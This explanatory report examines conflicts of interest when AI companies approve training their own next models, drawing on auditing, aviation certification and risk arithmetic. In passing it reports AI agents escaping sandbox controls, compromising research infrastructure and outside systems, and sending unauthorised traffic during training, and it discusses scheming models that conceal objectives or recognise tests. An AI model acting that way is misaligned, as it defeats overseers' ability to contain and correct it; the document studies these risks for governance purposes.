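# Conflicts of interest when AI companies approve the training of their own next models

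## What is being approved when AI trains the next AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each starts work on a replacement while its current model is still on sale. Training the replacement is called successor training, and AI systems now do a large share of the work.

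In most cases, the company that stands to gain from a new model also decides whether work on it may start and continue. The approver is the person or body whose permission the work needs. An approver has a conflict of interest when its own gain or loss could sway a judgement it owes to other people. How much that matters depends partly on which decision the approver is making. Several decisions lie between the first plan for a model and its sale, and they differ in what the approver can know and what a refusal can still prevent.

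### How a company makes a frontier model

Pretraining comes first. Engineers gather a huge body of text, code and other data, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers learns to predict each next piece of it. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Over many attempts, this produces an agent, a system that can take a long series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Much of the worry about training comes from this stage. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that agents trained to collect as much reward as they can might undermine human control in pursuit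 of goals that merely correlate with reward, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility.

During both stages and afterwards, testers look for dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for example, and for misbehaviour such as slipping past restrictions. Internal deployment comes next, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Release to customers comes last, though Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most capable systems to be used only inside the company.

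OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

AI systems help develop new models and help produce some of the evidence that an approver reads. At OpenAI, agents write research code, troubleshoot the computing systems and monitor training runs. Teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its sealed research environments so that engineers can find the weaknesses. Before a release, an automated system attacks the new model to test its defences. Afterwards, agents work alongside human reviewers to find customers who misuse it.

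### How far AI-driven research had gone by late 2026

AI-driven research is AI research in which AI systems do a large share of the coding, the experiments and the decision-making. People have long feared, and hoped, that it would lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model speeds up the development of a more capable one. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who in 1964 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone built a machine smarter than people. Some observers see the early stages of this loop in current practice, while others see people using better tools.

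If each AI model speeds up the building of the next, approvers may have less time to judge each one. Suppose the next model takes twelve months to build, and each model halves the time its successor needs. Four generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total, compared with 48 at a steady pace. The approver of the fourth model has six weeks to judge a system four generations beyond anything it knew at the start. Diminishing returns or a shortage of chips could stop the halving at any point, but researchers disagree about whether they would.

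OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most detailed company figures. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the human staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

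These numbers measure effort, and an hour of agent time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as they do. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The company also sorted agent use into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in all six, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI wrote that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but it did not specify which people.

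The best evidence on results, rather than effort, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Anthropic allowed to study its internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a year of progress at the old pace takes six months, and the range implies between four and about nine months. METR concluded that most of the gain probably came from AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

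Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations. Mowshowitz conceded that public models alone could support a milder account, in which there was one jump and otherwise little change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models. Still, a doubling is a large effect, and even the low end of METR's range implies that Anthropic is moving faster than before.

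The models are weaker at judgment. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed task length doubling every four months, and its new results, which add far longer tasks, still show some abilities growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is closer to this kind of work than to repairing code, which may be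 why humans still do most of the "decide" phase.

This may soon change. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first target with a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now gives March 2028 for the second. Christiano read this as a prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though OpenAI's wording is closer to a goal that it is making "strong progress" towards. Christiano's own forecast ranged from several months to several years. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May that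 he expected an AI model might train its successor from end to end within a year or two, though not in 2026 and perhaps first with a model well short of the frontier.

The consequences are less certain than the dates. Christiano thought that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Some researchers hope the same speed would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep pace. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

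### Four decisions, five possible approvers

An approver can say no at four points. It can refuse to start a training run. It can stop a run during pretraining, during reinforcement learning, or between the two. It can bar a finished or partly trained model from use in research on the next model. And it can refuse to release the model to customers.

The third decision is the easiest to miss because it can look like a routine software change, but it completes the cycle in which each AI trains the next.

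The candidates for approver are few:

- The chief executive, who runs the company and directs its money and staff.
- The board, which oversees the chief executive; at OpenAI one of its committees, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees safety decisions.
- The safety team, which tests the model and advises; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal committee of this kind.
- A trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board.
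- An outside body, such as a government agency or an independent evaluator.

Outside bodies have mostly been involved at the fourth point. Independent organisations assess some of OpenAI's models before deployment, and OpenAI publishes summaries of their work. In June 2026 the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer (reported in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The model already existed by then, and the request concerned who else could have access to it.

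### Why a check at release comes too late

An AI agent can do harm before release because, during training, it already runs programs, uses tools and sometimes reaches systems that its makers meant to close off. A release check comes too late to prevent that harm. OpenAI reported in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during internal security tests in 2026, its models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main actor was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reported, so no release check would have applied to it.

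Another case arose during reinforcement learning itself. On 20 September, an agent working on a search exercise found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. The episode seems to have done little damage, but it shows that a model can make contact with the outside world long before anyone has to decide whether to release it to customers.

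When OpenAI deploys a model internally for staff to use in everyday work, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls internal deployment a large change in risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning among the company's highest-risk work.

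A model that helps build its successor writes training code, prepares data and interprets experiments, and this work remains in the successor even if the company decides not to sell the first model. If the first model covertly pursues aims of its own, which researchers call scheming, it could use this role to gain resources and escape detection. Stix and colleagues treat this as one of the main routes to losing control of AI.

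OpenAI's rules partly reflect this. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches the more severe "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also provides for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes the full version, a rigorous safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to build towards.

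Still, there is a fair argument for waiting to decide. Nobody can test the model before a run begins, so an approver has only forecasts and the results of smaller runs. Training and internal use supply the missing evidence, and OpenAI uses what it learns from staff use when it decides on release. A refusal at the start also gives up whatever the model might have contributed to safety research. But by release, when the approver has the most evidence, the company has already spent the money. A refusal costs the least and prevents the most at the start, when there is the least evidence to support it. An approval at the start therefore makes sense only as permission to continue to the next check, where someone must also be able to refuse.

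### One run from proposal to internal use

Take an invented company with rules like OpenAI's. Its current model is Alder, and it wants to build Birch.

Alder's agents have carried out hundreds of small experiments and written most of the training code. A research director has picked the most promising design and proposes the run. The request goes to the people who allocate computing power, who are the heads of research and, for the largest runs, the chief executive. The board may see it as a line in a budget. The safety team can comment on the forecast, but it can't test Birch because Birch hasn't been trained yet.

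Pretraining ends, Birch scores better than forecast, and the director wants to begin reinforcement learning. If the company follows the practice that OpenAI recommended in September, the safety team first has to explain in writing why the run is safe to continue, including how engineers will isolate the model, what the monitors watch for, and who can halt the job. The people who read that document may also have approved the budget.

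Halfway through, a test suggests that Birch may have reached the "Critical" level in hacking. The safety advisory group recommends stronger safeguards, and perhaps a halt until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject such a recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. So the executives who want the model also decide whether to follow the advice to slow it down, unless the committee steps in.

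Suppose the safeguards satisfy them and Birch finishes training. Before staff may use it outside the sealed environment, it must pass a safety review covering its behaviour and how easily people can monitor it. The advisory group may also review the decision, though at OpenAI it does not necessarily review every one. Birch passes and becomes available in the staff's coding tools.

By the afternoon, the research teams have switched their agents from Alder to Birch, and Birch is running experiments for the next model, Cedar. Reviewers checked whether employees could use Birch safely. Unless the company's rules specifically require it, nobody has to ask whether Birch should also help design its own replacement. The trustees, if the company has any, chose some of the directors but took no part in approving Birch. Outside evaluators and government officials might first hear of Birch when the company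 prepares to sell it, unless a law or contract requires the company to involve them sooner.

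## How much do conflicts of interest bend an approver's judgement?

In the story of Birch, the executives who want the new model also rule on the advice to slow it down. This gives them a conflict of interest, whatever they decide. An executive with a conflict can still decide correctly, just as a judge might try a cousin fairly. Judges step aside in such cases because observers, and perhaps the judge too, couldn't tell whether the trial was fair.

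A bad approval can also come from incompetence, bad faith or honest disagreement, and each calls for a different remedy. Suppose Birch's hacking test gives an unclear result and the company continues training the model. If the staff misread the result, they need better tests or better instruction. If they understood it and lied, someone should be held responsible. If an equally well-informed person with nothing at stake might have read it the same way, there may be nothing to fix.

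A conflict of interest biases an approver's mistakes towards the more profitable decision, whereas an approver who is merely incompetent should sometimes stop a safe training run and sometimes continue a dangerous one. A single decision rarely reveals this bias, so detecting it requires many decisions and a reliable way to check whether they were right.

### How honest people reach slanted conclusions

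Much of the research concerns auditors, the outside accountants who certify that a company's published accounts are fair. Investors value an audit because it is independent, but *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that the audited companies hire the auditors, pay them and can fire them. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had approved Enron's misleading accounts before the company collapsed, and many people responded by looking for corrupt accountants.

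Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most auditors with conflicts of interest had no sense of doing anything wrong. In their account, which they called "moral seduction", the pressure to slant a conclusion builds so gradually that the professional doesn't notice it.

Part of the explanation is motivated reasoning. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. To them, this feels like ordinary care. At an AI company, the team might accept a reassuring test of Birch at once but rerun an alarming one, and have a sound technical reason for each decision.

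People are also more willing to go along with a self-serving proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Auditors are in this position, since the client writes the accounts and the auditor only accepts or rejects them. Most approvers of training runs are too, since a research director proposes the run and a committee says yes or no.

An approver's lapses can also escalate. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and the auditor lets that pass too, because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together. A company that approves successive AI models faces a similar pressure. If it approved Birch despite a certain worry, refusing Cedar over the same worry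 means admitting that the earlier approval may have been a mistake.

The timing of the consequences makes all this worse. An approver who refuses disappoints colleagues immediately and may lose income or standing, while the penalty for wrongly agreeing may never come. People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which participants' judgements leaned towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. If so, an approver's sincerity is poor evidence of impartiality, and a biased approver will usually have written no incriminating emails.

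Making people justify their decisions can improve or worsen their judgement, depending on whom they answer to. An auditor who answers to a client and knows what the client wants finds reasons to satisfy the client. People reason more self-critically when they must persuade someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they cannot guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to provide this kind of check, the Professional Standards Group, but the firm's top leaders overruled its advice on Enron.

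The evidence from real audits is weaker than the evidence from the laboratory. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. Some studies found that large consulting fees biased their audits, but other researchers disputed those findings. One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and gathering more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. They may have been right, but the data were still missing. An experiment in India later provided some, though for a different kind of auditing.

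### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to send its environmental regulator a yearly audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly picked about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for them.

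In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants by lottery. A central fund paid every auditor the same 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and was nearly double the average price in the ordinary group. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also paid more accurate auditors more. Towards the end, they made the same checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary group for comparison.

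In the ordinary group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often an auditor's pass was correct, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was truly within the limits. In the ordinary group, 56% of readings were within the limits and auditors passed about 85%, so a pass was correct about two times in three. That is little better than skipping the audit and presuming every reading was within the limits, which would have been correct 56% of the time. In the reformed group, 62% were within the limits and auditors passed about 67%,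 so a pass was correct about nine times in ten.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the less honest reporting in the other group is hard to blame on a few bad firms. The reform also cut the plants' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which could cut off their electricity.

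The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on each other, since without the surprise checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The experiment also isn't a clean test of moral seduction, because many auditors probably knew they were inventing numbers. The going price for an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements. People who know they are lying can choose to stop, which may be why paying for accuracy seemed to work in Gujarat when incentives for objectivity had not removed the bias in the laboratory.

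### Boeing engineers with the regulator's authority

In aircraft certification, the approver can work for the company seeking approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must certify that each new design meets its safety rules, but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own engineers. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, traces the practice to the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has also authorised companies, including Boeing, to run units of such engineers. The law requires these engineers to act independently of their employer when they do the FAA's work.

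The FAA relied on company engineers because it had few staff of its own and the engineers knew the aircraft. Around 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40. The agency argued that company engineers could handle routine checks while its own staff concentrated on new technology and the most safety-critical questions. Congress generally agreed, and in 2018 it told the FAA to make full use of delegation.

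By then the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Some people at Boeing had known of warning signs for years. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and that in several cases engineers with FAA authority failed to alert the agency to possible problems. Business Jet Traveler reported that in one of these cases an engineer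 raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but never took them to the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design.

The FAA's own staff offered limited protection. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) describes a finding that FAA managers, who were paid by the government, overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The House committee called this regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

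Conflicts of interest do not fully explain the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames faulty engineering assumptions and poor management. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If so, the rules were inadequate, and an impartial engineer applying them might also have approved the aircraft.

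Delegation also has a serious defence. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes an FAA statement that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". Some form of delegation had existed for about ninety years, during which flying had become much safer. Nobody has run a Gujarat-style comparison to see whether government engineers would have made fewer mistakes. The FAA would have needed far more staff to replace the company engineers, and would presumably have hired many of them from the same companies. This is a better defence of delegation in general than of how the FAA ran it. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the agency lacked a thorough way to determine how many staff it needed to oversee the programme.

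Congress kept delegation in 2020 but changed its terms. Boeing still employs and pays the engineers who act for the FAA there, but according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must now approve them individually and appoint safety advisers to stay in contact with them. Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with these engineers' work faces a civil penalty. Congress also removed an earlier instruction, recorded in the U.S. Code, that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions in a company's procedures manual.

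### Five tests of independence

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any approver. The table applies them to the auditors in Gujarat and to Boeing's engineers.

| Test | Ordinary auditor in Gujarat | Auditor in the reformed group | Boeing engineer acting for the FAA since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The plant | Researchers, by lottery | Boeing, with FAA approval |
| Who pays it? | The plant | A central fund | Boeing |
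| What does it see? | Pollution during three arranged visits a year | The same | The company's engineering work, from inside |
| Can it stop the work? | No, but the regulator can | No, but the regulator can | It can decline to approve a design finding |
| Who can remove it? | The plant, by hiring someone else | The regulator, but not the plant | Boeing as employer; the FAA can withdraw its authority |

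The reformed auditors saw no more than the ordinary ones and had no power to stop anything, but their reports became far more reliable. Much of the improvement came from the regulator's power to punish plants. Boeing's engineers saw far more than any outsider could, but they were paid by the company they might have to accuse, and their access would do little for the public if they kept quiet.

An approver who starts out independent can become less so if refusing could get them dismissed. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a model. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on the government securities it holds. Caputo proposes similar protections for safety teams inside AI companies. The board would ratify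 appointments, members would be protected from dismissal, and their funding would not depend on the company's growth. This would slow decisions and take resources from other work, and Caputo still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

An approver can do well on these tests and still judge badly. The FAA had public funding and the power to refuse a certificate, and its managers still sided with Boeing. Independence can also create bias. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for a useful model has a reason to refuse too often. An approver that fails all five tests may still be right, but outsiders can learn very little from its approval, as with a pass from an ordinary auditor in Gujarat.

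### A name, a date, a number and a stop

A power to stop something can also sit unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, draw on this case among many others to propose what an AI company should have to disclose about its own controls. When someone asks who can stop a training run, they want the answer to contain four things:

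- **A decision owner.** This must be a person whom others can question afterwards; a committee or a job title will not do.
- **A date.** The company gives the day on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- **A number.** It must be something an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop.** Someone must have used it, or tested it while independent observers watched. Otherwise, the company must admit that neither has happened.

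Birch's makers could name one employee who has been able to halt any reinforcement learning run since 1 March. They could add that staff had challenged 30 runs, changed six and stopped none, and that no outsider had yet watched a test of halting a run. An outsider could check this answer, so it would be better, though less impressive, than saying that a cross-functional committee carefully reviews all major training decisions, which gives none of these details.

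Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start by publishing such answers, which each company could do alone and without slowing down. Later, contracts and then laws would give the power to stop work to a supervisor whom the company neither pays nor can dismiss. They also want two times published for each new model: how long the company took to build it, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope it had fixed in advance.

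In the summer's security incident at OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. If models ever arrive six weeks apart, a two-month delay would mean that the successor is finished before anyone understands what its predecessor did.

Nobody has tried the proposal, and its authors describe their fifty historical precedents as illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, a conflict of interest they disclose. The authors also concede that people who answer personally for a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. Naming the decision owner does not remove the conflict, because a chief executive with a large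 shareholding has the same reasons to approve Birch after signing the form.

### Where the comparisons fit AI training badly

Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, so an engineer could return ten days later and show that an auditor was wrong. AI developers have useful tests for some dangerous abilities, but no instrument can measure how likely Birch is to seek power once it has wider access. This ambiguity leaves more room for motivated reasoning. It also makes bias harder to prove, because a second evaluator who disagrees may be no closer to the truth. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that does not arise when measuring smoke.

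Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and they could understand a smokestack without the plant's permission. Far fewer people can judge a frontier model, and those who can often depend on the developer for access to it, so choosing among them by lottery would achieve less.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a certificate covers a fixed design, while a model changes throughout its training and can do harm before anyone tries to certify it. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed it, but an AI company can't recall copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, once they get out. The long safety record that supports delegation in aviation also comes from generations of similar aircraft. An approver who judges each model by how the last one behaved has a much shorter record to go on, and the next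 model may differ in ways that affect its safety.

In one respect, AI company leaders may have better incentives than a factory owner, who can live away from the factory's pollution. Executives who believe their own warnings about losing control of AI know that they and their families would share the consequences, even if limited liability protects shareholders from paying for all of the damage. That is a reason to take their judgement seriously, but the incentive works only as well as their estimate of the danger, which a conflict of interest distorts. The danger is also uncertain and perhaps years away, while the drawbacks of refusing a training run are immediate.

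The most important difference is who holds the authority originally. Auditors and Boeing's engineers reported to a regulator that could overrule them, and the FAA could take back the authority it had delegated at any time. In most cases, an AI company that approves its own next training run isn't using authority delegated by anyone else, so no one can take it back.

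## How do money and competition change the risk a company will accept?

Whoever approves a training run has to weigh its danger against the cost of holding it back, which has grown quickly. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. The filing's prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, shows how much money now depends on the next model.

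### What a delay puts at stake

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026), who summarized the prospectus in *AI*. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion and the company made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters shown. Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion.

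That was 45% more than in the second quarter, but revenue had more than doubled the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by a rival's. Parekh writes that some investors were by then discussing a valuation of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion, after earlier talk of $2 trillion. If the weaker models explain even part of that change, falling slightly behind for a few months is very expensive.

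Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power over a period of years, which is roughly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing, and so far revenue has grown as its models have improved. Delaying a training run wouldn't waste all of this computing power, since the same chips can often be used to serve customers.

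A delay would not bankrupt Anthropic soon, either. At the end of June the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover a $10 billion loss thirteen times over. For now, the pressure on its approvers comes more from what the company could gain and the fear of falling behind than from any danger of running out of money.

Many employees share in that gain because AI companies pay them partly in shares. An employee whose shares are worth $3 million when the company is valued at $2 trillion would have $2.4 million at $1.6 trillion. This applies to the safety staff who test a model as well as to the people who sell it. A stock market listing makes the gain easier to spend because employees can sell their shares on the open market once any waiting period ends.

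SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, went public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year. A listed company reports its results every quarter, so outsiders soon see the financial cost of refusing to approve a model's training. Anthropic's share classes give its founders slightly more than half the votes on most shareholder matters, which protects them from impatient investors but doesn't remove their financial stake.

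### What Anthropic's prospectus says about AI-driven research

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by the company alone. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but wants any further restraint to apply across the industry.

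In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

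Lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over an omitted one. A warning about losing to competitors is standard, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic's directors would refuse to slow down. But investors can also sue over misleading claims, which makes a prospectus better evidence of a company's plans than a speech or a blog post. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, investors may be surprised when an approver refuses to allow training, and the approver will have to explain why the company is holding back something it had called essential to the business.

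### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the makers of Birch, the invented model from earlier, can either continue training it or wait until they have made it safe. Waiting costs $10 billion. The company's equity, the total value of its shares, is $1 trillion. A catastrophe would wipe out the equity and do $100 trillion of harm to society as a whole. These numbers are illustrative.

The highest risk worth accepting is the cost of waiting divided by the loss in a catastrophe:

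- For the company, $10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1%.
- For society, $10 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.01%.

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the company expects to lose $5 billion by continuing and $10 billion by waiting, so it continues. It avoids the $10 billion loss by exposing society to an expected loss of $500 billion. The decision is bad for the public even if everyone in the company agrees about the danger and calculates correctly.

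The gap comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose the full value of their shares, but they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the company had to pay for all $100 trillion of harm, and could, its limit would also be 0.01%. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

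The example assumes that waiting removes all the risk. If waiting removed only half of it, both limits would double. The example also assumes that the company cares only about expected profit, that waiting costs society the same $10 billion, and that someone can put a price on a catastrophe. A delay could cost society more, for instance by postponing new medicines, and society should then accept more risk than in the example. But the delay would have to cost society $1 trillion to raise society's limit to the company's 1%.

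A company may also care about more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. If Birch's makers counted harm to others at a tenth of its full value, their limit would fall from 1% to about 0.09%, a large improvement but still nine times society's limit.

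Nobody knows the chance that a single training run will cause a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't apply directly to one run. If a single run carried a hundredth of that risk, the chance would be 0.1% to 0.25%, which is low enough for the company in the example to continue but too high for society.

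### Would a disaster ruin the company anyway?

Defenders of company approval can point out that a catastrophe would destroy the company too, so its interests partly align with the public's. The example partly supports them, because even a perfectly selfish company refuses when the risk is above 1% to avoid losing $1 trillion.

For smaller disasters, the company's interests can align fully with society's. If an accident would do $500 billion of harm and the courts would make the company pay for all of it, the company and society would both accept a risk of up to 2%. Liability therefore gives a rich company a good reason to prevent most ordinary accidents. It works less well as the harm grows beyond what the company is worth, and the worst harms people fear from successor training are that large.

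A company in trouble also has less incentive to avoid risk. If the equity of Birch's makers falls to $100 billion and a delay still costs $10 billion, the highest risk they would accept rises from 1% to 10%, because they have less to lose. Large computing commitments make this more likely, since the company owes the same amount even when revenue falls short. An approver who acts responsibly while the company is thriving may therefore have less reason to do so after two bad years.

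### A rival who might do it anyway

Suppose that if Birch's makers waited, a competitor's model would have a 90% chance of causing any catastrophe that Birch would have caused. Waiting would then prevent only one catastrophe in ten, so both limits would rise tenfold, to 10% for the company and 0.1% for society. The company would still accept a hundred times as much risk as society would.

| Chance that the rival causes the catastrophe anyway | Company's limit | Society's limit |
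|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

Society's limit on acceptable risk also rises, so "our rivals would do it anyway" can be a sound argument even for someone who cares only about the public. But both limits depend heavily on how likely rivals are to do it anyway, and nobody can check that estimate. If it rises from 90% to 99%, the highest risk the company will accept rises from 10% to 100%, which means it would break even on a training run that is certain to end in catastrophe.

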